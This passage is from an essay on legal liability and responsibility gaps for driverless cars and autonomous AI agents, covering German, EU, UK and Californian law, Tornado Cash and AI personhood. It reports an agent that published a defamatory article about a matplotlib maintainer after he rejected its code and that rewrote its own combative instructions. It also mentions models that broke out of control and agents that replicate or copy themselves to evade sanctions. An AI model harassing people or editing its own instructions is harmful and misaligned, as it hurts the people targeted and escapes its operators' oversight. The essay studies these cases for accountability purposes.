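She would have the easiest claim in Munich. The German Road Traffic Act requires the holder of a vehicle, here the taxi company, to compensate anyone injured by the vehicle's operation unless *force majeure* caused the accident. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, explain that a fault in the car's automation doesn't normally count as *force majeure*, because it is part of the risk of running the car. She can claim directly from the holder's insurer without having to find out what went wrong with the software.

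German lawmakers kept this rule and adapted it to automation. They raised the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million when a highly automated or autonomous driving function causes them. The Act exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 kilometres an hour, unless they are driving autonomously.

If there had been a driver, the law would also have presumed the driver to be at fault unless they proved otherwise. Since 2021 a driverless vehicle has instead needed a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it from outside and approve its manoeuvres. The supervisor is liable only if a claimant shows that they carelessly breached their duties, and the holder must insure the supervisor's liability as well (Library of Congress, 2021). A technical supervisor is therefore less exposed to liability than a driver, which reduces the risk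 that they will become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The technical supervisor doesn't have to watch the road, because the car must be able to drive without constant monitoring. When the car reaches its limits, it must stop in as safe a place as possible, switch on its hazard lights and suggest manoeuvres for the supervisor to approve. It must also stop if the radio link fails, and it must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger people. These safeguards work only when the system detects a problem. The taxi that mistook the pedestrian for a shadow detected no problem, so its supervisor would have had no reason to intervene before it hit her.

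German courts have had little chance to test these rules. On 27 April 2026, no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for Level 4, the level at which a car needs no driver within a defined area. The Level 4 vehicles on the road were running under test permits.

According to the research service, an insurer that has paid the victim can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it often fails because it cannot prove a specific software fault and has limited access to the car's data. The pedestrian gets her €60,000, but the taxi company's insurer may bear the cost even if the manufacturer made the mistake.

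### The European Union's new product rules

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, should make claims against manufacturers easier. It defines software as a product, which settles a long dispute. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Each member state has to write it into national law, and Germany's version was still a draft when the research service described it in spring 2026.

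The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it was defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias argued that such behaviour leaves the manufacturer without enough control to be responsible. The directive takes the opposite approach to liability, since the manufacturer chose to sell a machine that could change.

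Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence no longer works for a defect caused by the product's software, by an update, or by the lack of an update needed to keep it safe, if the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through somebody else. Suppose the taxi was safe when the company bought it, but later learned to drive too close to crossings. If the manufacturer could have corrected this with a remote update, it cannot avoid liability by showing that the taxi was safe when it went on sale.

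Defects also become easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The pedestrian would no longer need to explain in detail why the software detected a shadow.

Foreseeability still matters. Unless a country has removed this defence, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. This is much harder to meet than a test of whether the manufacturer itself foresaw the problem, but the defence might cover some faults in learning systems.

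The directive is less useful to the victims of AI agents because it covers death, injury, and the loss of private property or data, but not purely financial loss. A user whose agent commits him to a sponsorship he cannot afford, as Sebastian Heyneman's agent did, would have to rely on other law.

### California

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in San Francisco. California has no equivalent of the German holder's strict liability, so the pedestrian would sue the company for negligence or for a defective product. The state's Vehicle Code defines the "operator" of an autonomous car as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. A manufacturer must show that it could pay a $5 million judgment before it tests such cars on public roads. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to serve a notice on the manufacturer when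 a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, also prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a bereaved customer wrong information about refunds. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

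The Californian law has a narrow effect, because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The taxi company cannot argue that nobody is liable because the car acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the mistake. In a negligence case, the second argument can protect the company almost as well as the first would have.

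When a person is supervising the system, a jury can assign them part of the fault, which can reduce what the company has to pay. A driverless taxi has no driver to share the fault. For example, in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend while the driver was reaching for his phone. The jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge let the verdict stand in February 2026.

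| Where the taxi hit her | Whom she would claim from | What she would have to prove | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, with a safety driver | The driver or a company at fault | Probably negligence or a defect | Service running since September |
| Britain, in an empty car on the government's list | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | In force, but no driverless passenger service by October |
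| Germany | The holder or its insurer | That the car's operation injured her | In force, but no Level 4 operating permits as of April |
| Anywhere in the EU, as a product claim | The manufacturer | A defect, which a court may have to presume | New rules for products marketed after 9 December |
| California | The taxi company or the manufacturer | Negligence or a defect | In force, with driverless services running |

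### The Cruise collision

The best-documented injury involving an empty taxi happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and fled. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

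On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The financial penalties came later, all for incomplete or false reporting. California's utilities regulator approved a penalty of $112,500 because Cruise had not promptly given it the full facts. The federal road-safety regulator imposed $1.5 million because the company's crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

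The three penalties total about $2.1 million, and none of them was for the woman's injuries. Cruise paid her separately, in a settlement that press reports put at $8 million or more. None of these official decisions blamed anyone at the company for what happened to her.

A human driver who hit somebody and then drove on with her under the car would face severe criticism, at the very least. By Himmelreich's definition, the dragging leaves a responsibility gap unless somebody is to blame for software that pulled over without checking where the victim was. Investigators could have asked whether Cruise's engineers should have anticipated the failure, but the official penalties depended on what the company reported afterwards.

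False reports are much easier to prove than careless design. The authorities could compare the reports with the video. Britain's 2024 Act takes a similar approach, making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information. The offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

### Why criminal law is harder

A person is usually guilty of a serious crime only if they did something forbidden and had a guilty state of mind, such as intending the result. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". Weeks later, the user discovers that the agent has set up a pyramid scheme and hired freelancers online to register the company and organise meetings. The user never intended a crime and the developer didn't foresee one. Each freelancer may have known only about their own small task.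 The agent is not a legal person, so no court can convict it.

Krook works through five situations of this kind and assesses the guilt of a user, a developer, an agent and hired workers in each. Only one of the 20 results is a clear case of guilt, that of a user who tells an agent to commit a crime. In ten, guilt depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party escapes liability. The gap in liability is smaller than this count suggests, because five of those nine results are for the agent, which could never be guilty. Humans and companies escape in only four of their 15 results, and one of those four is a user whom nobody can identify but who may well have intended the crime.

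Some crimes also do not require intent. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and a user who gives an agent a bank card and ignores repeated warnings that it is defrauding people might be reckless. A conviction still usually requires a serious failing by an identifiable defendant, so a court would acquit both the careful developer and the unsuspecting user.

In one respect, the gap is wider than Krook suggests. If a user asks an agent to commit a small fraud and it also commits blackmail, Krook thinks the user's guilt would depend on whether they foresaw that it might. English courts used to apply a similar rule to human accomplices, but the UK Supreme Court rejected it in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foreseeing another person's crime is now only evidence of an intention to help with it.

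Supervision matters more in criminal law than in compensation claims. Courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to act, but they make an exception for those who could have controlled the offender. Krook mentions *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), in which a car's owner was guilty of dangerous driving whether he was driving or sitting beside the driver and not stopping her. Krook observes that a developer isn't present in this way when somebody uses its model. An unsupervised taxi also has no one on board to oversee the driving.

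One solution is to make it a crime to release a system without supervision. The 2024 Act makes it an offence to use a road vehicle, or let somebody else use it, when nobody is in a position to control it. Journeys are exempt if an authorised self-driving feature is engaged and a licensed operator oversees the vehicle. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five if the vehicle seriously injures somebody and life if it kills somebody. Prosecutors need not prove that anyone intended harm or drove badly, but defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they didn't know the facts and could not reasonably have known them.

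This is a statutory form of tracing, since the offence lies in the earlier choice to send the vehicle out. It covers people who put an unapproved car on the road, but not a licensed company that follows the rules and whose vehicle still injures a pedestrian.

Krook goes further and proposes strict criminal liability for users when the risks are common knowledge, and for developers when an agent causes public harm. Strict liability is common for minor offences such as illegal parking, where the penalty is small and carries little stigma, but it is much harder to justify for serious crimes. Imprisoning a careful person would be open to the same objection as Champagne and Tonkens's blank check.

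### Paying for a harm and being to blame for it

If the Munich insurer pays the pedestrian €60,000, the payment doesn't establish that anyone did wrong. A settlement like the one with Cruise usually doesn't either. Only a court's finding of negligence or guilt comes close to establishing who is to blame.

Even a finding of negligence doesn't settle whether someone deserves blame, because courts measure people against a standard that some cannot meet. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver liable for crashing into a lamp post and injuring her instructor. She was doing her best, but she had not driven as well as a competent, experienced driver. That standard is a reasonable way to decide who pays, especially when the driver is insured, but few people would blame her. Likewise, a company can be legally negligent because its testing fell below the industry's standard,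 even if nobody who worked there deserves much blame.

Liability also does little for someone who mainly wants to know what happened. Lawmakers can require companies to record and disclose data, as they can under the 2024 Act, but the data may go to regulators and insurers. The pedestrian might receive full compensation but not the explanation that Kiener thinks the people involved owe her.

All these rules help a victim only if she can find a defendant who can pay. For cars, lawmakers have taken steps to ensure that there is one. Germany requires every car to have liability insurance. The 2024 Act requires a public register to name the self-driving entity for every authorised vehicle, and that entity must be of good financial standing. Under the new EU directive, a victim who cannot sue a foreign manufacturer can sue the importer. If no such party exists in the EU, she can ask the shop that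 sold the product to identify one or name its own supplier, and the shop becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month.

Nobody keeps an equivalent register of AI agents. Krook describes users who run freely available models that need no account, so investigators cannot find the person or the instructions the agent received. The EU directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If an agent built from such software empties somebody's bank account, there may be no manufacturer to sue, and the only person who could be liable may be an untraceable user.

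## Who answers for a system with no owner, or one that nobody can stop?

A user whom nobody can trace may still be entirely to blame for what an agent did. Other systems seem to have nobody behind them at all. Suppose a woman sets up an AI agent that resells concert tickets and pays for its own server out of the profits. After a year of legitimate sales, it starts selling tickets that don't exist, and several hundred people lose money.

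It could be hard to hold someone responsible for harm caused by an autonomous agent for four reasons. The person behind the agent may have died or forgotten about it while it kept running. She may still be following its sales but have registered everything under a false name. She may want to stop it but be unable to, because she put it on a network from which nobody can remove a program. Or she may never have heard of it, because one of her other agents created it.

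More people are usually responsible for an abandoned agent than it seems. If the woman forgot about it, she is at fault for letting a program handle other people's money with no end date. If she died, the buyers have a claim against her estate, and her heirs, like those of the researcher with the AI secretary, would have to stop the agent once they knew about it. If she has no heirs, English law passes her property to the Crown. Once a buyer shows the company that rents out the server what the program is doing, the company can also switch it off, and is at fault if it ignores the warning.

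If she used a false name, there is a culprit, though the police may never find her.

If nobody can stop the agent, nobody is to blame for failing to stop it, so responsibility depends on whether the person who deployed it should have done so. The standard for deploying it ought to be high. Someone who can recall a product can reasonably release it with a few undiscovered faults, because they can correct them later, but someone who gives up that power has to find the faults beforehand.

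If another agent created the system, blame traces back to the person who decided to let her agents create others. Suppose she starts with one agent, each agent starts a new one every week, and none ever stops. After ten weeks, there are 1,024 agents. She could not know what each one was doing, but she could have foreseen this and set a limit.

| Situation | Who can still act | Who may be to blame |
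|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | The server company, or heirs once they know | Whoever left it running with no end date |
| Owner untraced | The owner, and usually the server company | The owner |
| Unstoppable | Nobody can stop it, though others can limit access to it | Whoever released it, if that was careless or malicious |
| Created by other agents | The first agent's owner, or the server companies | Whoever let the first agent create others without limits |

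### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, law professor Jonathan Zittrain and AI scientist Joshua Joseph, propose sorting AI systems roughly as medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives. According to Harvard Magazine, that law treated most domestic dogs as safe, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and set out to eliminate wolves. One of their models is the Charter of the Forest of 1217, which required owners of dogs in and around the royal forests to have three claws cut from a dog's forefoot, which made it harder for the dog to chase the king's deer.

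Their "canine agentic framework" classifies systems by how dangerous they are and by their "domesticity", meaning how closely a system is tied to a responsible party or how far somebody can control it. Weinstock gives examples of all four resulting types in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, and Harvard Magazine adds others.

| Type | Danger | Responsible party | Examples |
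|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot; a New York City chatbot that told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI; a system that ranks emergency-room patients |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer; an open-source model that thousands of people have modified |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties somebody's crypto wallet; a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

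The framework is easy to remember, and it separates how dangerous a program is from whether it has an owner, two questions that people often confuse. But domesticity combines having a known owner with being under someone's control, and a system can have one without the other. Harvard Magazine presents the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI had lost control of them, yet within days everybody knew whose they were. When a pit bull slips its lead, people still ask its owner for compensation. Somebody may also have perfect control over an agent that looks like a stray to everyone else. It is useful to know both whom to sue and who can stop the system, and a single scale cannot show which of them is missing.

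Weinstock accepts that if his agent creates another agent, he is responsible for both. He thinks this no longer holds when thousands of agents report to one another, because none of them then has a relationship with any principal, meaning a person on whose behalf it acts.

But somebody still started the first agent, so a long chain only hides the principal or weakens their blame, as with the agents that organised a conference. The case is harder when many chains meet. Imagine that agents belonging to forty companies trade with one another and jointly set up a new agent to settle their payments. No company asked for it, and each contributed a little to it. That agent has forty principals, so it is an instance of the problem of many hands. It would have no principal only if all forty companies closed and nobody took over their affairs.

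The Harvard group makes three proposals for systems at the wild end of the scale. First, agents would carry digital collars, which are standard data identifying the agent, its owner and what it may do. A bank's website could turn away an agent without a collar, and a shop might let it browse but not buy. Second, funds paid for by industry or governments would compensate victims who cannot trace anyone responsible. Third, the law might allow an agent to become something like a corporation, which can sue and be sued in its own name. Weinstock hopes that uncontrolled agents might then domesticate themselves, as wolves are thought to have done when behaving well near villages got them fed.

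### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Weinstock's example of a fox seems to be a case from February 2026, in which the AI agent turned out to have an owner. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes the case. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib. After Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a long article attacking his character.

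Shambaugh turned the code down because Matplotlib required a human in the loop who could show that they understood any new code. He also explains that he had reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online nevertheless took the agent's side.

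The incident exposed a difference between projects' rules. In *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, Manita and Amari (2026) compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations and found that only matplotlib and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, explicitly covered agents that act without a person's approval. The other four hold "the contributor" responsible but don't address the possibility that the contributor might be a program. One of them was SymPy, a mathematics library to which the same agent had also submitted code. A SymPy contributor wrote on its mailing list that the policy assumed a responsible human, so nobody would be held accountable for an agent. Manita proposed an amendment on 13 February, but the project closed the proposal without adopting it, and the question was still open in May.

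SymPy could have filled the gap in its rules with one sentence saying that whoever runs an agent is responsible for what it submits. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now comes close to this. It makes contributors responsible for what their tools produce, forbids agents to submit code or post comments directly, and warns that people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI may be banned. But such a rule is of little use to maintainers who can't find out who runs the agent.

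In this case the operator came forward, though anonymously. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator kept switching between models from different companies, so no company could see everything the agent did. The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond by itself and not ask.

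The operator denies having ordered the article or read it before it appeared. Shambaugh puts the probability that the agent wrote and published it without instructions at 75 percent. He gives a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand. He cites activity records as evidence of autonomy, since they show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that period.

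Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters which explanation is right, because in any of them harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. It matters a good deal for blame, though none of the three leaves a responsibility gap. If the operator ordered the article, the operator deliberately attacked Shambaugh, using the agent as a tool. If a human wrote it, the article was not the work of an autonomous system. If the agent acted alone, the operator may have been careless in setting it up, so the details of the set-up matter.

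The agent's personality came from a short file in plain English. It described the agent as a scientific programming god, included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and allowed the agent to edit the file. The operator doesn't know when some of the most combative lines appeared. If the operator wrote them, a public quarrel was a fairly predictable result of instructing an agent to push back and then to answer its critics without asking first. If the agent added them, the operator's mistake was to let it rewrite its own instructions without reviewing the changes. The file required the agent to notify its user of any changes, so in that case the operator either received a warning or relied on a rule that didn't work.

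The operator's clearest fault was failing to stop the agent after learning of the harm. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally, and kept it running for six days after the article appeared, though one command could have ended the harm. The power to switch an agent off undermines a claim made in a comment posted from the agent's account, that an operator is less responsible than an employer because an employer can discipline or dismiss a subordinate while an operator can only add a note to the instructions. The agent was unsupervised, but it seemed unstoppable only to people who didn't know it had an operator.

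Shambaugh eventually received an explanation that he can't verify and, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, an apology in case the experiment had harmed him. He has no named person to sue. He contrasts this with what happened after the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him. The site admitted the mistake, the reporter apologised, and more than a thousand readers knew whom to criticise.

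A digital collar would have given him a name to pursue, but only if the operator had fitted one. GitHub, the site that hosts the code, could refuse agents without collars, though an operator could still let an agent use an account that appears to belong to a person. Collars therefore depend on someone checking who the owner is. The owner's name need not be public. In most countries the police can look up a car's owner from its number plate, but a passer-by can't easily do so. A similar rule for agents would protect operators with good reasons for anonymity and still let a court find the ones who had done harm.

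How hard it was to trace the operator also depended on who was looking. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but decided not to publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. GitHub and the companies whose models the agent used presumably had account or payment records. A court might well have been able to identify the operator from this evidence, but that is a lot to ask of a volunteer who has been the target of one abusive article.

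### Software that its makers cannot change

Tornado Cash is harder to control, but its makers are known. It mixes cryptocurrency by having many people pay into a common pool and later withdraw to fresh addresses, so an observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. The pools are programs on Ethereum, a network of computers that all keep the same records and run the same code. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter the pools, so nobody can change or delete them as long as the network runs.

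This appealed both to people who wanted privacy that no company or government could take away and to thieves. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued. On 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law covers property, which the court took to mean something a person can own. An owner can normally keep others out, but nobody can do that with these pools, not even the people who wrote them. The ruling applied only to the programs that nobody could change. The judges left it to Congress to update the law, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

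So some software has no owner, at least according to one American court, but that doesn't mean nobody answers for it. The hackers are to blame for laundering what they stole, whatever tool they used. Prosecutors have also pursued the developers, in cases that rest on different views of what a developer does wrong.

Dutch judges convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, and he appealed. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the presiding judge described Tornado Cash as a tool intended for criminals by its nature and design. On that view, building and releasing it was already wrong. American prosecutors concede that creating it was not itself a crime. They say that Pertsev's fellow founder Roman Storm went on to maintain and update the service and collected millions in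 fees, although he knew that sanctioned hackers were using it. Storm could have maintained the service even though nobody could alter its pools, because people mostly reached them through a website that the founders could alter.

A New York jury found Storm guilty in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, which carry up to 20 years each. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash* reports that the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, has scheduled a second trial on those two charges for 26 April 2027. She has yet to decide whether to overturn the guilty verdict. Storm's lawyers rely on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that knowing about customers' copyright infringement does not make an internet provider liable unless it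 also intended the infringement, for instance by encouraging it or tailoring its service to it.

The American approach suggests a useful way to divide responsibility for an unstoppable system, based on which parts people still control. For the permanent part, the maker can be at fault only for the original decision to release it. But few systems are entirely permanent. Someone runs the website, takes the fees or supplies the next version, and each of those people can stop. Storm's case will test how much they must know and intend before they can be punished for continuing.

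Tornado Cash is also simpler than an AI agent would be. Its pools make no choices and did exactly what their makers designed them to do, so the makers had to predict only who would use them. Anyone who put a learning agent on the same kind of network would also have to predict how it would behave, and could not correct a mistake afterward. It is difficult to think of a commercial purpose that would justify the risk.

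### Making the system itself answer

If no person can answer for a system, perhaps the system itself could be held responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, published by a team at Google DeepMind in October 2025, argues that societies create legal persons to solve practical problems and can give each kind whatever rights and duties it needs. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without anyone having to show that it was conscious. An AI agent could similarly have a duty to pay for damage without a right to vote or a claim to be treated kindly.

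The paper's main model is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is on the other side of the world, hidden behind several companies. Courts therefore allow a claimant to sue the ship itself. Officials arrest it in port, and if its owner doesn't defend it, the court sells it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize the money an agent holds or "arrest" its software.

The ship has two advantages that an agent may lack. It is a physical object, so an official can detain it in port. A court can freeze an agent's bank account, but it can't seize the Tornado Cash pools or cryptocurrency to which only the agent holds the key. A ship is also valuable, which is why owners come to court to get it back. If nobody owns an agent, nobody will come, and the victims get only what is in its account.

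That is why *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also proposes that agents have funds. It adapts the Roman *peculium*, a sum that a slave's owner set aside for the slave to do business with. The owner was liable for the slave's debts only up to that amount. A digital version would require each agent to have registered capital or insurance before it could trade.

The paper considers a simpler rule, that every agent must have a human or corporate owner, and finds it insufficient. Owners die or hide, and an owner who is found may argue that the agent's decision was neither controllable nor foreseeable. That argument is a reason to change the rules on owners' liability, as lawmakers have already done for cars. The problem of dead or hidden owners shows that some people will break the rule, as some do with car registration, but no country has responded by making unregistered cars legal persons.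 Courts also don't always need personhood to take assets. American law lets the government bring a case directly against property without treating it as a legal person, as in *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*, which an appeals court decided in 2006.

The objection that nothing gets punished is strongest if the point of a sanction is to make a wrongdoer suffer, as Sparrow thought. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* lists other purposes. Taking an agent out of service protects the public, correcting it may prevent a repetition, and a sanction might even deter. The paper cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that AIs with no property have nothing to lose, and that giving them some would let the law influence them as it influences companies. An agent built to protect its budget could respond to a predictable fine without minding it as a person would.

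None of this requires the agent to be to blame. Selling a ship settles a debt, and would be just as reasonable if the crew had done nothing wrong. The paper also cites an argument that sanctioning a machine can satisfy people's desire for justice after a harm. That may be true for some people, but the buyers of the false concert tickets would probably care more about getting their money back, and would hardly feel that deleting the ticket agent had humbled anyone.

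Sanctions are also easy to evade. Unlike people, who can't readily change their fingerprints or relatives, an agent can copy itself and come back under another name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to a company that closes to escape its debts and reopens the next day. It suggests identities that nobody can transfer, money that agents forfeit if they misbehave, and a permanent record of which agent created which. Companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve agents whose registration a court has cancelled. As Shambaugh observes, however, open models already run on people's own computers, where no supplier can refuse service.

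A more serious worry is that owners would use their agents to avoid liability. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised it in 2017, when the European Parliament was discussing "electronic persons". To illustrate the effect of a capped fund with hypothetical figures, suppose an owner runs 200 agents, each with a deposit of $5,000 and an annual profit of $2,000, and one agent in a hundred does $1 million of damage in a year.

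| | If victims can claim only the deposit | If each agent must have full insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before losses | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected cost to the owner | $10,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss left with victims | $1,990,000 | None |
| Would he run the agents? | Yes | No |

The deposit makes the agents seem to cover their costs, but the victims bear nearly all of them. Full insurance would cost at least $10,000 per agent, five times the agent's profit, so he would give up the business, as he should.

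Shipping law has a similar problem. An American statute of 1851 lets shipowners limit their liability to the ship's value after the accident, unless they knew about the fault or were involved in it. When the *Titanic* sank, its owner invoked this limit. The remaining property, mostly lifeboats, was worth about $92,000 with fares and freight included, and more than 1,500 people had died. The owner eventually settled for a larger sum.

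The comparison with companies has a similar weakness. A company protects its shareholders from most of its debts, but it also has directors, who have legal duties and can go to prison. Courts can sometimes disregard the company if people use it as a front for fraud. An agent with no people behind it has no directors to prosecute, and if there are people behind it, they may have set it up as a legal person so that nobody would look for them. A court often can't tell at the outset whether anyone is behind an agent.

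The safest version of the proposal would let victims sue the agent as well as everyone they can already sue. They could take what the agent holds and still pursue its owner, as claimants can usually sue both a ship and its owner. This would rarely hurt an honest owner with proper insurance. It would remove the main advantage of using an agent to avoid liability, and victims could still take the agent's assets when the owner really has gone.

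### Do ownerless systems exist yet?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* expects cases without an identifiable owner to become common, but its examples are hypothetical. In one, an agent settles disputes so reliably that people keep using it after its owner dies. Circumstances then change and its decisions become harmful, but switching it off would disrupt everyone who relies on it, as closing a very large bank would. The parts of such a system are already available, since agents can hold money, rent servers and run on models that anyone can download.

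None of the known cases involves an AI agent with nobody to answer for it. The agent that attacked Shambaugh seemed to have no owner for several days before its owner became known. Researchers linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents months after it happened. The Tornado Cash pools do lack an owner, according to the appeals court, but they are not agents, and their makers are known.

Successful searches for an agent's owner can't rule out ownerless agents, because from the outside an ownerless agent looks the same as an untraced one. Successful searches are also the ones people hear about. When an agent steals someone's savings and no owner turns up, the victim learns only that the search failed. Weinstock thinks it would be short-sighted not to consider that many agents may already be operating outside human control. That possibility is a reason to prepare for such agents, but it isn't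 evidence that they exist.

It may not matter much to the victim whether the system's owner is missing or never existed. A compensation fund could pay in either case without waiting for the search for an owner to end, then recover the money from any owner found later.

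## Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

The driverless taxis in fleet A were carefully tested and kill fewer people than human drivers would. One of them kills a cyclist because its software failed to detect her. The insurer pays her family in full, and investigators find nobody at fault.

The family may still want to know what happened, to hear an apology, and to see the company correct the software. The company can do all of this even if it did nothing wrong. But if they also want somebody punished, the company cannot satisfy them, however willing it is to help, because there is no culprit to punish.

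### The wish to punish someone

Danaher argued in 2016, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, that machines will leave this wish unsatisfied more and more often. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone to punish, either that agent or somebody responsible for it.
2. As robots take over more tasks, they will cause more of the harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or the people who make and use them.
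4. Robots are not fitting targets for punishment, and often their makers and users will not be either.
5. So people will often want a punishment that nobody deserves.

Danaher's argument begins with psychological research suggesting that people who punish care more about what an offender deserves than about preventing the next offence. If so, telling the cyclist's family that the company has fixed the software won't remove their wish to see someone punished.

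Danaher expects three consequences. People may pick scapegoats, or they may lose confidence in a legal system that seems to let killers go. The third, more hopeful consequence is that the public may be more willing to listen to reformers who think the law should stop punishing people for the sake of retribution.

A supervisor who had no time to brake would be no more appropriate to blame than the company's engineers, but blaming her might still satisfy people's wish to blame someone. She would then be a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. This may be part of why people find supervised systems comforting, but it is not a good reason to have a supervisor.

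### Four gaps instead of one

Punishment and blame are only part of what can be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps and argue that most writers have focused on the first. They don't discuss absent supervisors separately, so the last column of the table is inferred from their definitions.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example | Effect of having no supervisor |
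|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | An avoidable crash that nobody could individually predict or prevent | Can open the gap, if a supervisor would have had time to act |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis reached with AI | Small, apart from the loss of a witness |
| Public accountability | The explanation that public bodies owe to citizens | Contractors who could not or would not explain errors in American welfare systems | Can widen the gap, if the system replaces officials who dealt with people directly |
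| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager who sincerely thinks that limiting her product's harms is not her job | Depends on whether others take over the supervisor's duties |

Supervision does little for moral accountability. A doctor who sees every patient and reads every result still can't explain a diagnosis when neither she nor the software's designers know how the software reached it.

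Public accountability depends more on having a person involved. A welfare officer who refused somebody's claim could tell them why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that when software decides, much of the officer's discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, who are often employed by private firms and whose work citizens rarely see. An agency could still appoint an official to investigate complaints and explain decisions. She would not be supervising the software, since she would hear of mistakes only afterwards, but she would do much to close this gap in accountability.

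Having a supervisor can even create the fourth gap. Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking by a second in the Tempe car partly because an operator was there to take over. Engineers who know the car will have no operator cannot leave the problem to one, though they may still ignore it.

So the clearest gap left by an absent supervisor is in culpability, and it arises only where a supervisor could have prevented the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to care about this gap. People who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and people may begin to doubt that anyone can put a wrong right. The cyclist's family has been compensated, so the first and last reasons matter most in their case.

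### Reasons not to mind

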